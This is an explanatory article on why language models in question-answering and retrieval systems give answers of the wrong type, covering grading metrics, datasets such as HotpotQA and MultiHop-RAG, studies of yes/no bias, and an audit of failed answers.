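# Right evidence, wrong kind of answer: how language models miss the answer form a question asks for

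## What the failure is and where it arises

Answer-format misalignment is an error that language models make when they answer questions from documents. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that write text piece by piece, having learned from a very large body of writing how text tends to continue. The model's input contains the evidence that settles the question, but its final answer is not in the form that the question or an accompanying instruction calls for. For example, a user asks which of two companies earned more, and the model replies "yes" or "a technology company". Researchers have not agreed on a name for this error, but they have found it in question-answering tests, in systems that search documents, and in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

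### Five replies to one question

*MultiHop-RAG* (Tang and Yang, 2024), a set of test questions about news articles, gives this example: "Did Netflix or Google report higher revenue for the year 2023?" This is a multi-hop question, meaning that answering it requires combining facts from at least two passages. Suppose a search step has found both companies' reports, the text the model receives includes both revenue figures, and Google's is larger. Five possible replies follow.

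"Google" is correct.

"Yes" is the wrong answer type. The answer type is the kind of thing a question asks for, such as a person, a date, a number, a list or a yes/no. This question asks for one of two names, and "Yes" doesn't show whether the model concluded that Google earned more, concluded that Netflix did, or reached no conclusion.

"A technology company" is a generic label that names a category when the question asks for a particular member of it. It applies to Google, and most people would say it applies to Netflix too, so it doesn't help choose between them. Such vagueness is fairly common in practice. *CounterRefine* (2026), which adds a second round of search to check a draft answer, describes the drafts it improved as often nearly correct but too coarse or under-specified.

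"Google reported higher revenue" names the right company in the wrong surface format. Surface format covers presentation, such as length, units and tags, and does not change the kind of answer. Whether this reply is an error depends on who receives it, since a person would accept it but a program that expects a bare name may reject it.

"Netflix" is a plain wrong answer. It has the right type and the right length, and it is false.

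Answer-format misalignment, in the strict sense, covers answers of the wrong kind, such as "Yes" and "a technology company". Graders and researchers regularly confuse it with surplus words and with plain wrong answers. A strict grader that counts every long-winded answer as a format failure overstates the problem, while a grader that puts "Yes" in the same category as the wrong answer "Netflix" hides it in the general error rate.

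### From the question to the grade

Most of the evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a set-up in which a search step fetches passages and a language model answers from them. Tang and Yang write the last part of the process as

$$\mathrm{LLM}(q, \mathcal{R}_q, \mathrm{prompt}) \rightarrow \mathrm{answer},$$

where $q$ is the question, $\mathcal{R}_q$ the set of passages that the search returned for it, and the prompt whatever further instructions the developer has added.

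The process starts with the wording of the question, which can itself lead to a "Yes". "Did Netflix or Google report higher revenue" opens like a yes/no question. Linguists call it an alternative question, and in speech, intonation usually makes clear that the speaker wants a choice. In writing, a literal-minded reader could take it to ask whether either company reported higher revenue than before, and "Yes" would then be a proper reply.

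The next stage where errors can arise is the search. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of a kind common in industry and listed the errors that arise at each stage. Their system cuts the documents into chunks, retrieves those most similar to the question, has another model rerank them, and passes the best to the model that writes the answer. Faults at these stages tend to produce answers of the "Netflix" kind. In one case, the question was which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had received the longer prison sentence. The system answered Torres, with four years. Price had received eight, but the reranker placed the passage about Price too low for it to reach the answering model. The answer has the right type but is wrong because half the evidence was missing, so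 no instruction about format would have helped.

The passages then go to the reader, the model that turns the question and passages into an answer. In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) say the reader must filter out noise, follow formatting instructions and produce the output. All four errors can arise at this stage. A reader can misread the figures and answer "Netflix", or read them correctly and go wrong only in the last few words. In Tang and Yang's formula, the requirement that the answer be a company name can come only from $q$ or from the prompt. The passages supply the facts but not the required form, yet they are usually by far the longest input. Tang and Yang supplied six chunks per question, up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the question was about a sentence long.

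Many systems let the model reason at length and then use a program to extract the final answer. *BOS Summary* (2026), for example, takes whatever follows the marker "Answer:". The extracted answer may not match the conclusion the model reached in its reasoning. *MindTopo* (2026), a test of reasoning about topology, has a category for outputs with this mismatch. An output belongs in this category if its reasoning leads to "Google" but its answer field contains "Yes".

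Last, a grader compares the final string with a reference answer. The grader cannot change the reply but can misclassify it, and the sentence about Google is the most likely to be misclassified.

One symptom can come from several of these stages, which makes such a system harder to repair. *DataSpace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse collections of data files, traced 136 failures of the model Grok 4.5 to their origins. In 74, the submitted table had the wrong number of columns. In 58 of those, the agent had the result it needed but made an error when writing out the answer. The other 16 began with earlier errors in reading the task, extracting or matching data, or doing the computation.

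### Exact match and token F1

Two scores are the most common for grading short answers. *SQuAD* (2016), a set of over 100,000 reading-comprehension questions, used both, and papers from 2026 still use them.

Both start by normalising the reply and the reference, which means putting them in lower case, removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing repeated spaces. Exact match (EM) then asks whether the two strings are identical. For a reply $\hat{a}$ and a reference $a$,

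$$\mathrm{EM}(\hat{a}, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{norm}(\hat{a}) = \mathrm{norm}(a) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats reply and reference as bags of words, ignoring their order, and counts the words they share. Let $m$ be that number, $|T(\hat{a})|$ the number of words in the reply and $|T(a)|$ the number in the reference. Precision $P$ is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the reply, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

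$$P = \frac{m}{|T(\hat{a})|}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{|T(a)|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If the model's answer and the reference share no words, F1 is 0. When a question has several acceptable references, the grader takes the highest score among them. *LitSeg* (2026) includes this convention in its definition of EM.

If "Google" is the only reference, the sentence "Google reported higher revenue" shares one of its four words with it. Its precision is 1/4 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The five replies score as follows.

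| Reply | What is wrong with it | EM | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | wrong answer type | 0 | 0 |
| a technology company | generic label | 0 | 0 |
| Google reported higher revenue | surface format | 0 | 0.4 |
| Netflix | wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

All four replies score zero on EM. F1 gives credit only to the one a human reader would have accepted anyway, while "Yes", "a technology company" and "Netflix" still score zero. We therefore can't tell from these scores alone how often a model had the right finding but put it in the wrong form.

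A partial score also doesn't mean that an answer is partly right. Suppose the reference were the whole sentence "Google reported higher revenue". The reply "Netflix reported higher revenue" would share three of its four words and score 0.75, while the correct "Google" would score 0.4. Numbers written as words cause a similar problem. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) gives the example of "Fifty years", which scores 0.5 against "50 years".

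*Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) notes that HotpotQA, an older set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, treats yes, no and no-answer references as special cases. The scoring code in PyTerrier, a toolkit for search experiments, reproduces HotpotQA's rule, which sets F1 to 0 if either the reply or the reference is "yes", "no" or "noanswer" and the two differ. "Yes" against "Google" scores 0 with or without this rule, but the rule matters when the reference is "yes". The reply "Yes, Google did" would ordinarily get 0.5, because one of its three words matches the reference. Under HotpotQA's rule it gets 0, the same as "no".

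People don't get perfect scores on these measures either. In SQuAD, one annotator's answers scored 77.0% on EM and 86.8% on F1 against the other annotators' answers. Most of the mismatches involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". A model's shortfall on EM therefore includes some disagreement about where an answer begins and ends.

### Candidate causes

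Six explanations are in play. They do not exclude one another, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Ambiguous wording is the one cause that lies in the question itself. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests that combine images with reference texts, describes a question about an animal's mating period. The reference answer was "Spring", but the evidence also gave the months, which were at least as good an answer. The audit kept the reference answer and changed the question to ask "Which season". Alternative questions ("A or B?") can cause similar problems. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), which tests how models judge short stories in several languages, leaves one comparison of yes/no replies out of its results because a yes or no does not answer an alternative question.

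Another explanation is that nothing in the system fixes the answer type before the model starts to write. Older systems often had such a step. The system in *Knowledge Graph Question Answering using Graph-Pattern Isomorphism* (2021) used the question to predict the type of answer, such as a date or a true/false value, and whether to expect one answer or several, then discarded candidates that did not fit. SQuAD restricted every answer to a stretch of words from the passage, so a stray "Yes" could hardly arise. Its baseline model also used grammatical features to steer towards the right type, but removing the phrase labels lowered F1 on the development questions only from 51.0% to 50.4%. A language model that writes freely has no such filter unless a developer adds one, though the claim that the missing filter causes the failure is inferred, not measured.

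Long passages may also weaken the effect of instructions, so that a model is less likely to follow a request for a company name after several pages of financial prose. Or the instructions may conflict, as when the developer requires a yes or no and the user asks for a name. Both explanations are plausible but thinly documented. The closest observation in Barnett and colleagues' case studies is of a related but different failure, in which a model does not extract an answer that is in the passages, typically because they contain noise or contradictory information.

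Drift during reasoning is the idea that a model loses track of the request as its reasoning grows longer. *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (Pahuja, Brokman and colleagues, 2026) turns the user's request into a structured summary and keeps it in every agent's instructions, partly to make the agents less prone to drift from the objective as they reason. *MindTopo*'s category for answers that contradict their own reasoning is also consistent with drift, although a slip in the last step would produce the same output.

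The remaining explanation is grading error, in which a correct reply is marked wrong. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of why models fail to recall facts, reports that accuracy was lower under strict exact match (EM) than under a model judge (a language model that decides whether an answer is correct), because EM rejects correct answers that contain extra words.

### Names in the literature

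Papers file the failure under many labels, and the labels do not cover the same replies.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, uses the term conversion failure for cases where the evidence supports the right answer but the model's answer has the wrong value, entity or form. The term is broad. If the passages the model cites support "Google", it covers answers of the wrong form, such as "Yes" or "a technology company", and also the wrong entity, such as "Netflix". Xia distinguishes conversion failure from failures to find, select or combine the evidence.

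Leung and colleagues use the term contextual misalignment for a response that is factual and draws on related material but does not address the query. In their example, a request to summarise the facts of a crime got the verdict and the sentence instead. The answer "a technology company" would fit this category well enough. A language model assigned the error labels, and contextual misalignment was its most frequent choice for only 14 of 832 errors on one dataset. That count is uncertain because the model agreed with human annotators on the error type only 40.3% of the time, and it could easily have placed some cases in the neighbouring categories of incomplete answer (17 errors) and misinterpretation (178).

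*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "format error" for answers that are correct in meaning but fail exact match, such as "27 years old" for "27". That is nearly the opposite of the failure described here, for which "format error" sounds like the obvious name. The paper's procedure checks for format errors first, and only then checks whether the evidence was sufficient. The sentence about Google would be a format error. "Yes" does not mean the same as "Google", so it would go on to the evidence check and be classed as a reasoning error. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) has a similar category, "format discrepancy mismatch", which also covers answers that keep the right meaning.

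Pahuja and colleagues describe answer-format grounding failure, where an agent's plan is sound but its answer is in the wrong format. Their example is 116 written as 116000, which another grader might reasonably call a wrong number. The largest failure category in the *DataSpace* audit is answer materialization, with 71 of the 136 failures. Most of these 71 were tables with columns added or left out, and only three of the 136 came from choosing the wrong source. In *LLMEval-Fair*, a long-running comparison of models on university exam questions, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) sort wrong answers by hand into five groups, one of which is format compliance.

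Papers mostly classify generic labels separately from format errors. Barnett and colleagues distinguish wrong format, where the model ignores a request for a table or a list, from incorrect specificity, where the answer is too general or too specific for the user's need. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks models to predict the outcomes of experiments, likewise separates insufficient specificity (overly generic answers) from constraint violation (ignored instructions). A rate of "format errors" in one paper and a rate of "conversion failures" in another may therefore cover almost entirely different replies.

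## Comparison questions in HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG

HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG both mix questions that call for a yes or no with questions that call for a name, and the two kinds can be worded almost identically. "Did Netflix and Google both report higher revenue?" calls for a yes or no, while "Did Netflix or Google report higher revenue?" calls for a company, so "Yes" is the wrong kind of answer to the second question.

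### Answer types in the two datasets

HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, describe two main types. A bridge question requires the reader to identify an intermediate entity first. For example, to find out when the singer of Radiohead was born, a reader first has to work out that the singer is Thom Yorke. A comparison question compares two entities of the same category, as in "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" For these, the researchers compiled 42 lists of similar entities and showed each worker paragraphs about two entities picked at random from the same list.

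Some comparison questions are yes-or-no questions, such as "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?", which is about two rock bands. Yang and colleagues added them for variety and to make sure systems had to read both paragraphs. They considered "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" "not ideal", because someone who had read only the article on Iron Maiden could already answer "Iron Maiden". "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both articles. They objected to how little reading the first question required, and took it for granted that the answer to "Is A or B...?" is a name.

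Yes/no questions are a small minority in HotpotQA. In a sample of 100 questions, Yang and colleagues found that 6% had yes or no as the answer, while 30% had a person, 13% a group or organisation and 9% a date. Researchers usually compare their systems on the development set, which has 7,405 questions. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) removed the yes/no questions from this set and had 6,947 left, so 458 questions, or 6.2%, were yes/no. *Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reported that 79.9% of the set were bridge questions and 13.9% were comparison questions answered by a piece of text, typically a name. Roughly three in ten comparison questions therefore take a yes or no.

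MultiHop-RAG has a very different mix of questions. GPT-4 wrote all 2,556 from claims in news articles, following Tang and Yang's instructions for four types of question.

| Type | Questions | Share | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 816 | 31.92% | the name of an entity |
| Comparison | 856 | 33.49% | usually yes or no |
| Temporal | 583 | 22.81% | yes, no, or a word such as "before" |
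| Null | 301 | 11.78% | "insufficient information" |

Tang and Yang do not give the exact share of questions with yes/no answers. The upper limit is roughly 56.3%, the combined share of comparison and temporal questions. About 27% of the questions begin with "does".

Tang and Yang made up the question about Netflix and Google to explain what a comparison question is, using an imaginary collection of financial reports, and it is not typical of the dataset. One question in the dataset is whether a CNBC report on Nike's net income and an article in *The Age* on Treasury yields both reported a decrease, and the answer is "Yes". The instructions to GPT-4 called for comparison questions answered by a comparative adjective, a statement of alignment, or a simple yes or no, but not by a company name. A system can therefore do well on MultiHop-RAG's comparison questions without being able to handle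 "Did A or B...?". Practice on such a set could make the error more likely, since replying yes or no to anything that starts with "did" or "does" would usually be right, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Tang and Yang also looked through wrong replies from Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. They blamed its errors on comparison questions on its handling of negation, which leads it to choose wrongly between yes and no. They did not mention replies of the wrong type.

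### Why "Did A or B...?" invites a yes

Linguists contrast alternative questions, such as the one about Netflix and Google, with polar questions, which take a yes or no. Formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that studies meaning with the tools of logic, often represents a question as the set of its possible answers. Let $p$ be "Netflix reported higher revenue" and $q$ be "Google reported higher revenue". The two readings of "Did Netflix or Google report higher revenue?" are then

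$$\text{polar: } \{\,p \lor q,\; \neg(p \lor q)\,\} \qquad\qquad \text{alternative: } \{\,p,\; q\,\}.$$

On the polar reading, the user wants to know whether at least one of the two statements is true, and "Yes" means that at least one is. On the alternative reading, the user assumes that one of them is true and wants to know which.

The word order fits both readings. "Did Netflix or Google report a loss?" has the same structure, and "Yes" is a sensible reply to it. The word "higher" rules out the polar reading of the revenue question. If the question compares the two companies with each other, "Yes" would be true whichever had the higher revenue, unless their revenues were equal, so it would tell the user nothing. People see this easily, but a model that relies on the opening words could miss it. Rewording the question as "Which company reported higher revenue, Netflix or Google?" removes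 the ambiguity, because a question that starts with "which" has no polar reading. The word "who" has the same effect in HotpotQA's question about basketball players.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes*, the study of how models judge short stories, put both kinds of question to eight models in six languages. The polar version was of the form "Was what Finn did wrong?", the alternative version offered "wrong or right?", and a third version ended in "or not?". In one condition the models had to start their reply with yes or no, and a fixed rule translated that word into a judgement. The rule yielded a judgement for 98.8% of openings after the polar question and 98.2% after the "or not" version. The word "or" is therefore not a problem in itself, because "Wrong, or not?" still contains only one claim, which "yes" affirms.

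The alternative question contains two claims, so the rule assigned no meaning to a bare yes or no and could interpret only 1.0% of 61,920 openings. A model judge read 2,737 of these replies in full and found that 2,554 (93%) chose one of the two claims. The models usually stated their choice after the first word, so a program that kept only that word would have lost the answer. The instructions required a yes or no, so these figures do not show how often a model would say "yes" without that requirement.

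Even after a polar (yes-or-no) question, a bare "yes" can be hard to interpret. Linguists such as Anders Holmberg distinguish languages by what "yes" affirms after a negative question. In Japanese, "yes" in reply to a neutral "Do you not agree?" means that the person answering does not agree, while an English speaker who disagrees may say either "yes" or "no". Language models show similar variation. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, the first word and the full sentence had conflicting readings in 3.3% of replies to plain polar questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

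### Readers with an answer-type classifier

Before large language models became dominant, most reader models for HotpotQA selected their answers from the passages, as SQuAD's did, so they could not answer "yes" or "no" unless the word occurred in the text. Yang and colleagues therefore added a classifier to their baseline system that labeled each question "yes", "no" or "span" (a continuous stretch of words from the passages). The system gave a "yes" or "no" label as its answer; if the label was "span", it then searched the passages for the most probable stretch of text.

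The Hierarchical Graph Network of Fang and colleagues kept this design in a stronger reader. It represents the question, paragraphs, sentences and named entities as points in a graph, passes information along the links between them, and then makes several predictions at once. During training, the system adjusts itself to reduce a total error of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{start}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{para}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sent}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{entity}} + \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{type}}.$$

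The first two terms penalise a wrong start or end of the answer span, and the next three penalise wrong choices of paragraph, sentence and entity. The last term penalises a wrong answer type. The weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ set how much each of the last four terms counts. Training thus penalised errors in the answer's type separately from errors in its content.

*Graph Attention with Hierarchies for Multi-hop Question Answering* (He, Gorinski and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a retrained copy of this reader and for an extended version. The extension adds links between the question and individual sentences, and updates the graph one level at a time. The table gives exact match (EM) by question type on the development set. The systems received ten paragraphs per question, always including the two that contained the evidence.

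| Question type | Example | Share of questions | Retrained reader, EM | Extended reader, EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no comparison | "Is Obama younger than Trump?" | 6.19% | 81.22 | 85.81 |
| Name comparison | "Who is younger, Obama or Trump?" | 13.90% | 65.50 | 68.42 |
| Bridge | "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" | 79.91% | 63.08 | 64.95 |

These results are now of historical interest, and the retrained reader scored somewhat lower than Fang and colleagues reported. Yes/no questions look easiest partly because a guess between two words is right about half the time and a one-word answer cannot lose credit for an extra word.

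The retrained reader must also have classified at least 81.22% of the yes/no questions correctly, because it could not get one right without first classifying it as a yes/no question. The scores don't show how often it answered "yes" to a name question. Any such mistakes would be among the 34.5% of name comparisons it got wrong, which He and colleagues do not break down.

Fang and colleagues examined 100 questions on which their system scored an F1 of zero. None of their six error categories is for answers of the wrong type. Fifteen of the errors were failures to count or compare. In one of these, the system was asked which band had more members, Mastodon or Hole. It picked Hole, which was incorrect but was the right type of answer. The paper describes such choices as random.

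The classifier distinguished only between yes, no and text answers, so it could not stop a system from choosing the wrong kind of text. For example, one question asked how Ada Lovelace was related to Lord Byron in a play. The answer was "his daughter", but the system replied "strained relationship", a phrase in the passage describing how they got on. Another error was in the dataset itself. The reference answer to "Were the films Tonka and 101 Dalmatians released in the same decade?" was a description of one of the films, so the system's correct answer, "No", scored zero.

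A large language model replaces both the classifier and the span selector by writing an answer word by word. It can therefore produce answers such as "before" or "insufficient information", which MultiHop-RAG requires and which may not occur in the passages. But developers can no longer inspect or correct a separate decision about answer type before the answer appears. The model chooses between "Yes" and "Google" as it chooses its first word, and that choice also depends on everything else that affects how a text is likely to begin. Developers also lose the record, which older systems kept, of whether the classifier or the span selector had gone wrong. Researchers can't easily establish how much the lack of a separate decision reduces accuracy, because the newer models are also much better at reading, and a comparison between old and new systems would mix the two effects.

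*Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?* (2023), an early study of ChatGPT, analysed its replies to 200 HotpotQA questions and found related errors. In one case, ChatGPT treated a choice between two items as a choice among three. The study also has a category for answers that are too general or too specific, such as "author" where the correct answer was "playwright". This is a mild case of a generic label, which a yes/no/span classifier would not have prevented.

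### The pull towards yes or no

A general preference for saying yes or no, if models have one, might help explain why they give these answers when a question asks for a name. Several studies have measured such preferences, but only with questions that can properly be answered yes or no, or true or false.

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) tested whether GPT-4o and three smaller open models say "no" too often. They used seven datasets, including HotpotQA. Four of the datasets consist of short-answer questions, which they had GPT-4o rewrite as yes/no questions such as "Did Jan Francis play Penny in Just Good Friends?" Half of the rewritten questions contained the right answer, making "yes" the correct reply, and about half contained a wrong one.

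They then asked each question in two formats. In one, the model had to reply yes or no. In the other, it chose between two options with the same meaning, which did not require it to write the word "no". For each format, they subtracted the accuracy on questions whose correct answer was yes, $D_p$, from the accuracy on those whose correct answer was no, $D_n$:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}(D_n) - \mathrm{Acc}(D_p).$$

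The negative bias score is half the difference between the formats, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_{\text{yes/no}} - \Delta_{\text{options}})$. A positive score means the model leans further towards "no" when it has to write the word than when it chooses from options. Before this test, the researchers checked which questions each model could answer from memory by asking them without any documents and allowing the model to decline. On the HotpotQA questions that GPT-4o could not answer from memory, $\Delta$ was 0.243 in the yes/no format and −0.156 with options, so the score was about 0.20.

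For questions that a model could not answer from memory, the score was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset (85.7%). Song and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut in which a model that lacks the relevant knowledge tends to say "no". They also tried giving the model the relevant passages and asking it to reason step by step. The table shows the effect on questions that the models could not answer from memory, with scores calculated from the published values of $\Delta$ and averaged over the datasets.

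| Model | Question alone | With reasoning | With passages | With passages and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Passages greatly reduced the bias in the three models with a clear bias. Reasoning usually increased it, though often only slightly. In one example, GPT-4o correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* had attended the University of Toronto. When it reasoned step by step, it identified the author, Matt Cohen, but said there was no widely available information about his having studied there, and answered incorrectly.

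Models differ in which answer they favor. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on the same problems as short-answer, multiple-choice and true/false questions. On 300 logic puzzles, the small model Gemma 7B chose correctly 99.33% of the time when the answer was "true" and 19.00% of the time when it was "false". GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, at 16.33% and 92.67%. The researchers noticed that models tended to pick "true" or "false" before solving the problem, and tried adding an instruction to solve it first. In some cases, a model guessed wrong, then worked out the correct result but didn't change its answer.

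Newer models are still biased toward "no". *Same Judgment, Different Yes* asked about each story in two opposite ways, such as whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. In all 48 combinations of model and language, the models said "yes" to a description less often than they said "no" to its opposite. The gap averaged 22 percentage points, ranging from about 10 for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol, to about 38 for Qwen3.8-27B. When the models chose between two lettered statements, they slightly favored the second. In an "A or B?" question, a bias like that would produce the wrong name rather than a stray "yes".

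These biases may explain why a model answers "Yes" to a question that asks for a name, but the evidence is weak. The studies measure how models choose between yes and no when a question calls for one of the two, not whether they choose these words over a name. The most consistent preference is also for "no", so if it carried over to name questions, we would expect at least as many stray "No" replies as "Yes" replies. In the study by Song, Yu and Yoon, the bias was weak once the model had the relevant passages, as it does in answer-format misalignment. The grammar of the question seems a more likely cause of a stray "Yes" than a general preference for the word.

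No one appears to have published a count of how often language models reply yes or no to questions that ask for a name. Error analyses of HotpotQA come closest, but they sort failures by the reasoning the question requires. *PRISM* (2025), a multi-hop system that divides the work among several language-model agents, had found all the evidence for about 37% of its mismatched HotpotQA answers. Bridge questions accounted for 83.8% of all mismatches, slightly more than their 79.9% share of the development set, so comparison questions do not seem to fail unusually often. The analysis does not include a count of mismatched answers that were a bare "yes" or "no". Researchers who have kept their systems' replies could count them by checking the roughly 1,030 name comparisons in the development set.

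## An audit of 300 failed answers: how often the evidence was right

Nobody has counted wrong-type answers directly, but several studies have counted a broader category, wrong answers given when the evidence was right. Xia made the most detailed count, using 18,000 answers from five open models and a human check of 300 failures. In the largest group of those 300 failures, the model answered wrongly even though the passages it cited supported the correct answer.

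### Four versions of every question

A model's accuracy doesn't show where its answers come from, because the model may answer correctly from memory or answer wrongly even when given the right passages. Xia therefore asked each model every question in four versions that differed only in the evidence supplied.

- No evidence: the model sees only the question, so its score reflects what it already knows or can guess.
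- Full context: the model sees a long text in which the supporting passages are mixed with irrelevant ones.
- Retrieved evidence: the model sees three chunks of that text, chosen by a keyword search.
- Oracle evidence: the model sees only the annotated supporting passages, so retrieval cannot be at fault.

When the input contained passages, the model had to cite the ones that supported its answer. Output that a program could not parse counted as wrong.

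The models were Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-Small3.1-24B, all small enough to run on a single server card. The five models each answered 900 questions in four versions, giving 18,000 answers in total. Of the questions, 200 were synthetic, 200 came from HotpotQA and 500 came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia. The main score was a relaxed token F1, which also ignores accents and certain suffixes in the synthetic data. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B.

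| Questions | No evidence | Full context | Retrieved | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.975 | 0.903 |
| HotpotQA | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.186 | 0.549 | 0.378 | 0.774 |

On the synthetic questions, the model did much better with three chunks than with the whole text. On the Wikipedia questions, it did worse with three chunks, largely because the search missed supporting passages. The search found all of them for only 54% of the HotpotQA questions.

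In the oracle setting, the five models read only the annotated passages and scored between 0.761 and 0.830 on HotpotQA. Retrieval could not have caused the loss of roughly a fifth of the available credit, although annotated passages sometimes lack a helpful neighbouring sentence.

### The recovery ratio

Xia combines these scores into a ratio that measures how much of the benefit of oracle evidence a model keeps under more realistic conditions. If $S_{\text{no}}$ is the score without evidence, $S_{\text{oracle}}$ the score with oracle evidence and $S_c$ the score in condition $c$ (full context or retrieved evidence), the ratio is

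$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{no}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the model did as well as with oracle evidence, and 0 means that the passages did not help at all. For Qwen2.5-14B on HotpotQA, the average scores over groups of similar questions were 0.212 without evidence, 0.763 with the full context and 0.793 with oracle evidence. The ratio for full context is therefore

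$$\frac{0.763 - 0.212}{0.793 - 0.212} = \frac{0.551}{0.581} \approx 0.948.$$

With retrieved evidence, the average score was 0.593 and the ratio 0.656. The official figures are slightly lower, at 0.906 and 0.639, because the study calculates the ratio for each group, limits it to between 0 and 1, and then averages the results.

The ratio is meaningless for groups where oracle evidence doesn't improve the score, so the calculation excludes them. For this model, it excluded nine of 38 groups, and the 13 questions in those nine were all comparison questions. The model scored 0.698 on them both with no evidence and with oracle evidence. It may have known some of the answers, and a guess between two names is often right. The ratio therefore omits some of the questions that the model might answer with "Yes" instead of a name.

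The ratio can also fail to reflect errors of form at all. Xia shows that it stays the same if every score is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose that, whatever evidence it had, a model lost all credit on a quarter of its otherwise correct answers because it put them in the wrong form. All three scores would fall to three quarters of their former value, and the ratio would not change. A researcher has to look at the answers to find such errors.

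### Rules for sorting the failures

A program sorted the answers into six categories by comparing each answer with the reference and the cited passages with the annotated ones.

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Localization | The answer is wrong, and the citations include almost none of the supporting passages. |
| Selection | The citations include some supporting passages but miss a required one or contain many irrelevant ones. |
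| Integration | The citations largely match the supporting passages, but the answer is wrong. |
| Conversion | The cited passages support the correct answer, but the answer given has the wrong value, entity, format or normalised form. |
| Success | Both the answer and the citations meet the criteria. |
| Parse | The program cannot read an answer and citations from the output. |

Integration and conversion failures are hard to tell apart. Suppose a model cites both companies' revenue reports and answers "Netflix" when Google earned more. It may have failed to compare the two figures (an integration failure), or it may have compared them correctly and then written the wrong name (a conversion failure). The answer and citations are the same in both cases, and the rules give no way to decide between them.

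### The human check

To test the program's labels, Xia and an annotator who asked not to be named each sorted the same 300 failed answers without seeing those labels or each other's. They then settled their disagreements, still without seeing the program's labels.

| Label | Annotator A | Annotator B | Final human label | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 71 | 78 | 81 | 74 |
| Selection | 56 | 75 | 84 | 71 |
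| Integration | 30 | 18 | 16 | 74 |
| Conversion | 136 | 120 | 110 | 81 |
| Parse or format | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The annotators chose the same label for 213 of the 300 answers, or 71%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but kept their overall proportions. The counts in the table give a $p_e$ of about 0.296, so kappa is (0.710 − 0.296) / (1 − 0.296) = 0.588. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually call a value near 0.6 moderate.

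The program did considerably worse, matching the final human label for 154 answers, or 51%, with a kappa of 0.355. It used the integration label 74 times and the humans used it only 16 times, so at least 58 of the program's integration labels were wrong by the humans' judgement. Those 58 account for about 40% of all the disagreements.

The split between integration and conversion failures is thus unreliable, but their total gives an estimate of how often the model cited the right evidence and still failed. This happened in 126 of the 300 failures (42%) by the final human labels and in 155 (52%) by the program's labels.

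### What 110 out of 300 means

The 110 conversion failures do not give a prevalence rate, because the sample was stratified, meaning that it drew deliberately from different datasets, models, evidence conditions and program labels. This is a sensible way to test a set of labels, since rare ones would otherwise hardly appear, but the proportions in the sample partly reflect how it was put together.

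The proportion of all failures that received the conversion label varies widely. When Qwen2.5-14B answered with retrieved evidence, the program gave this label to 88% of its failures on the synthetic questions and to less than 1% of its failures on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

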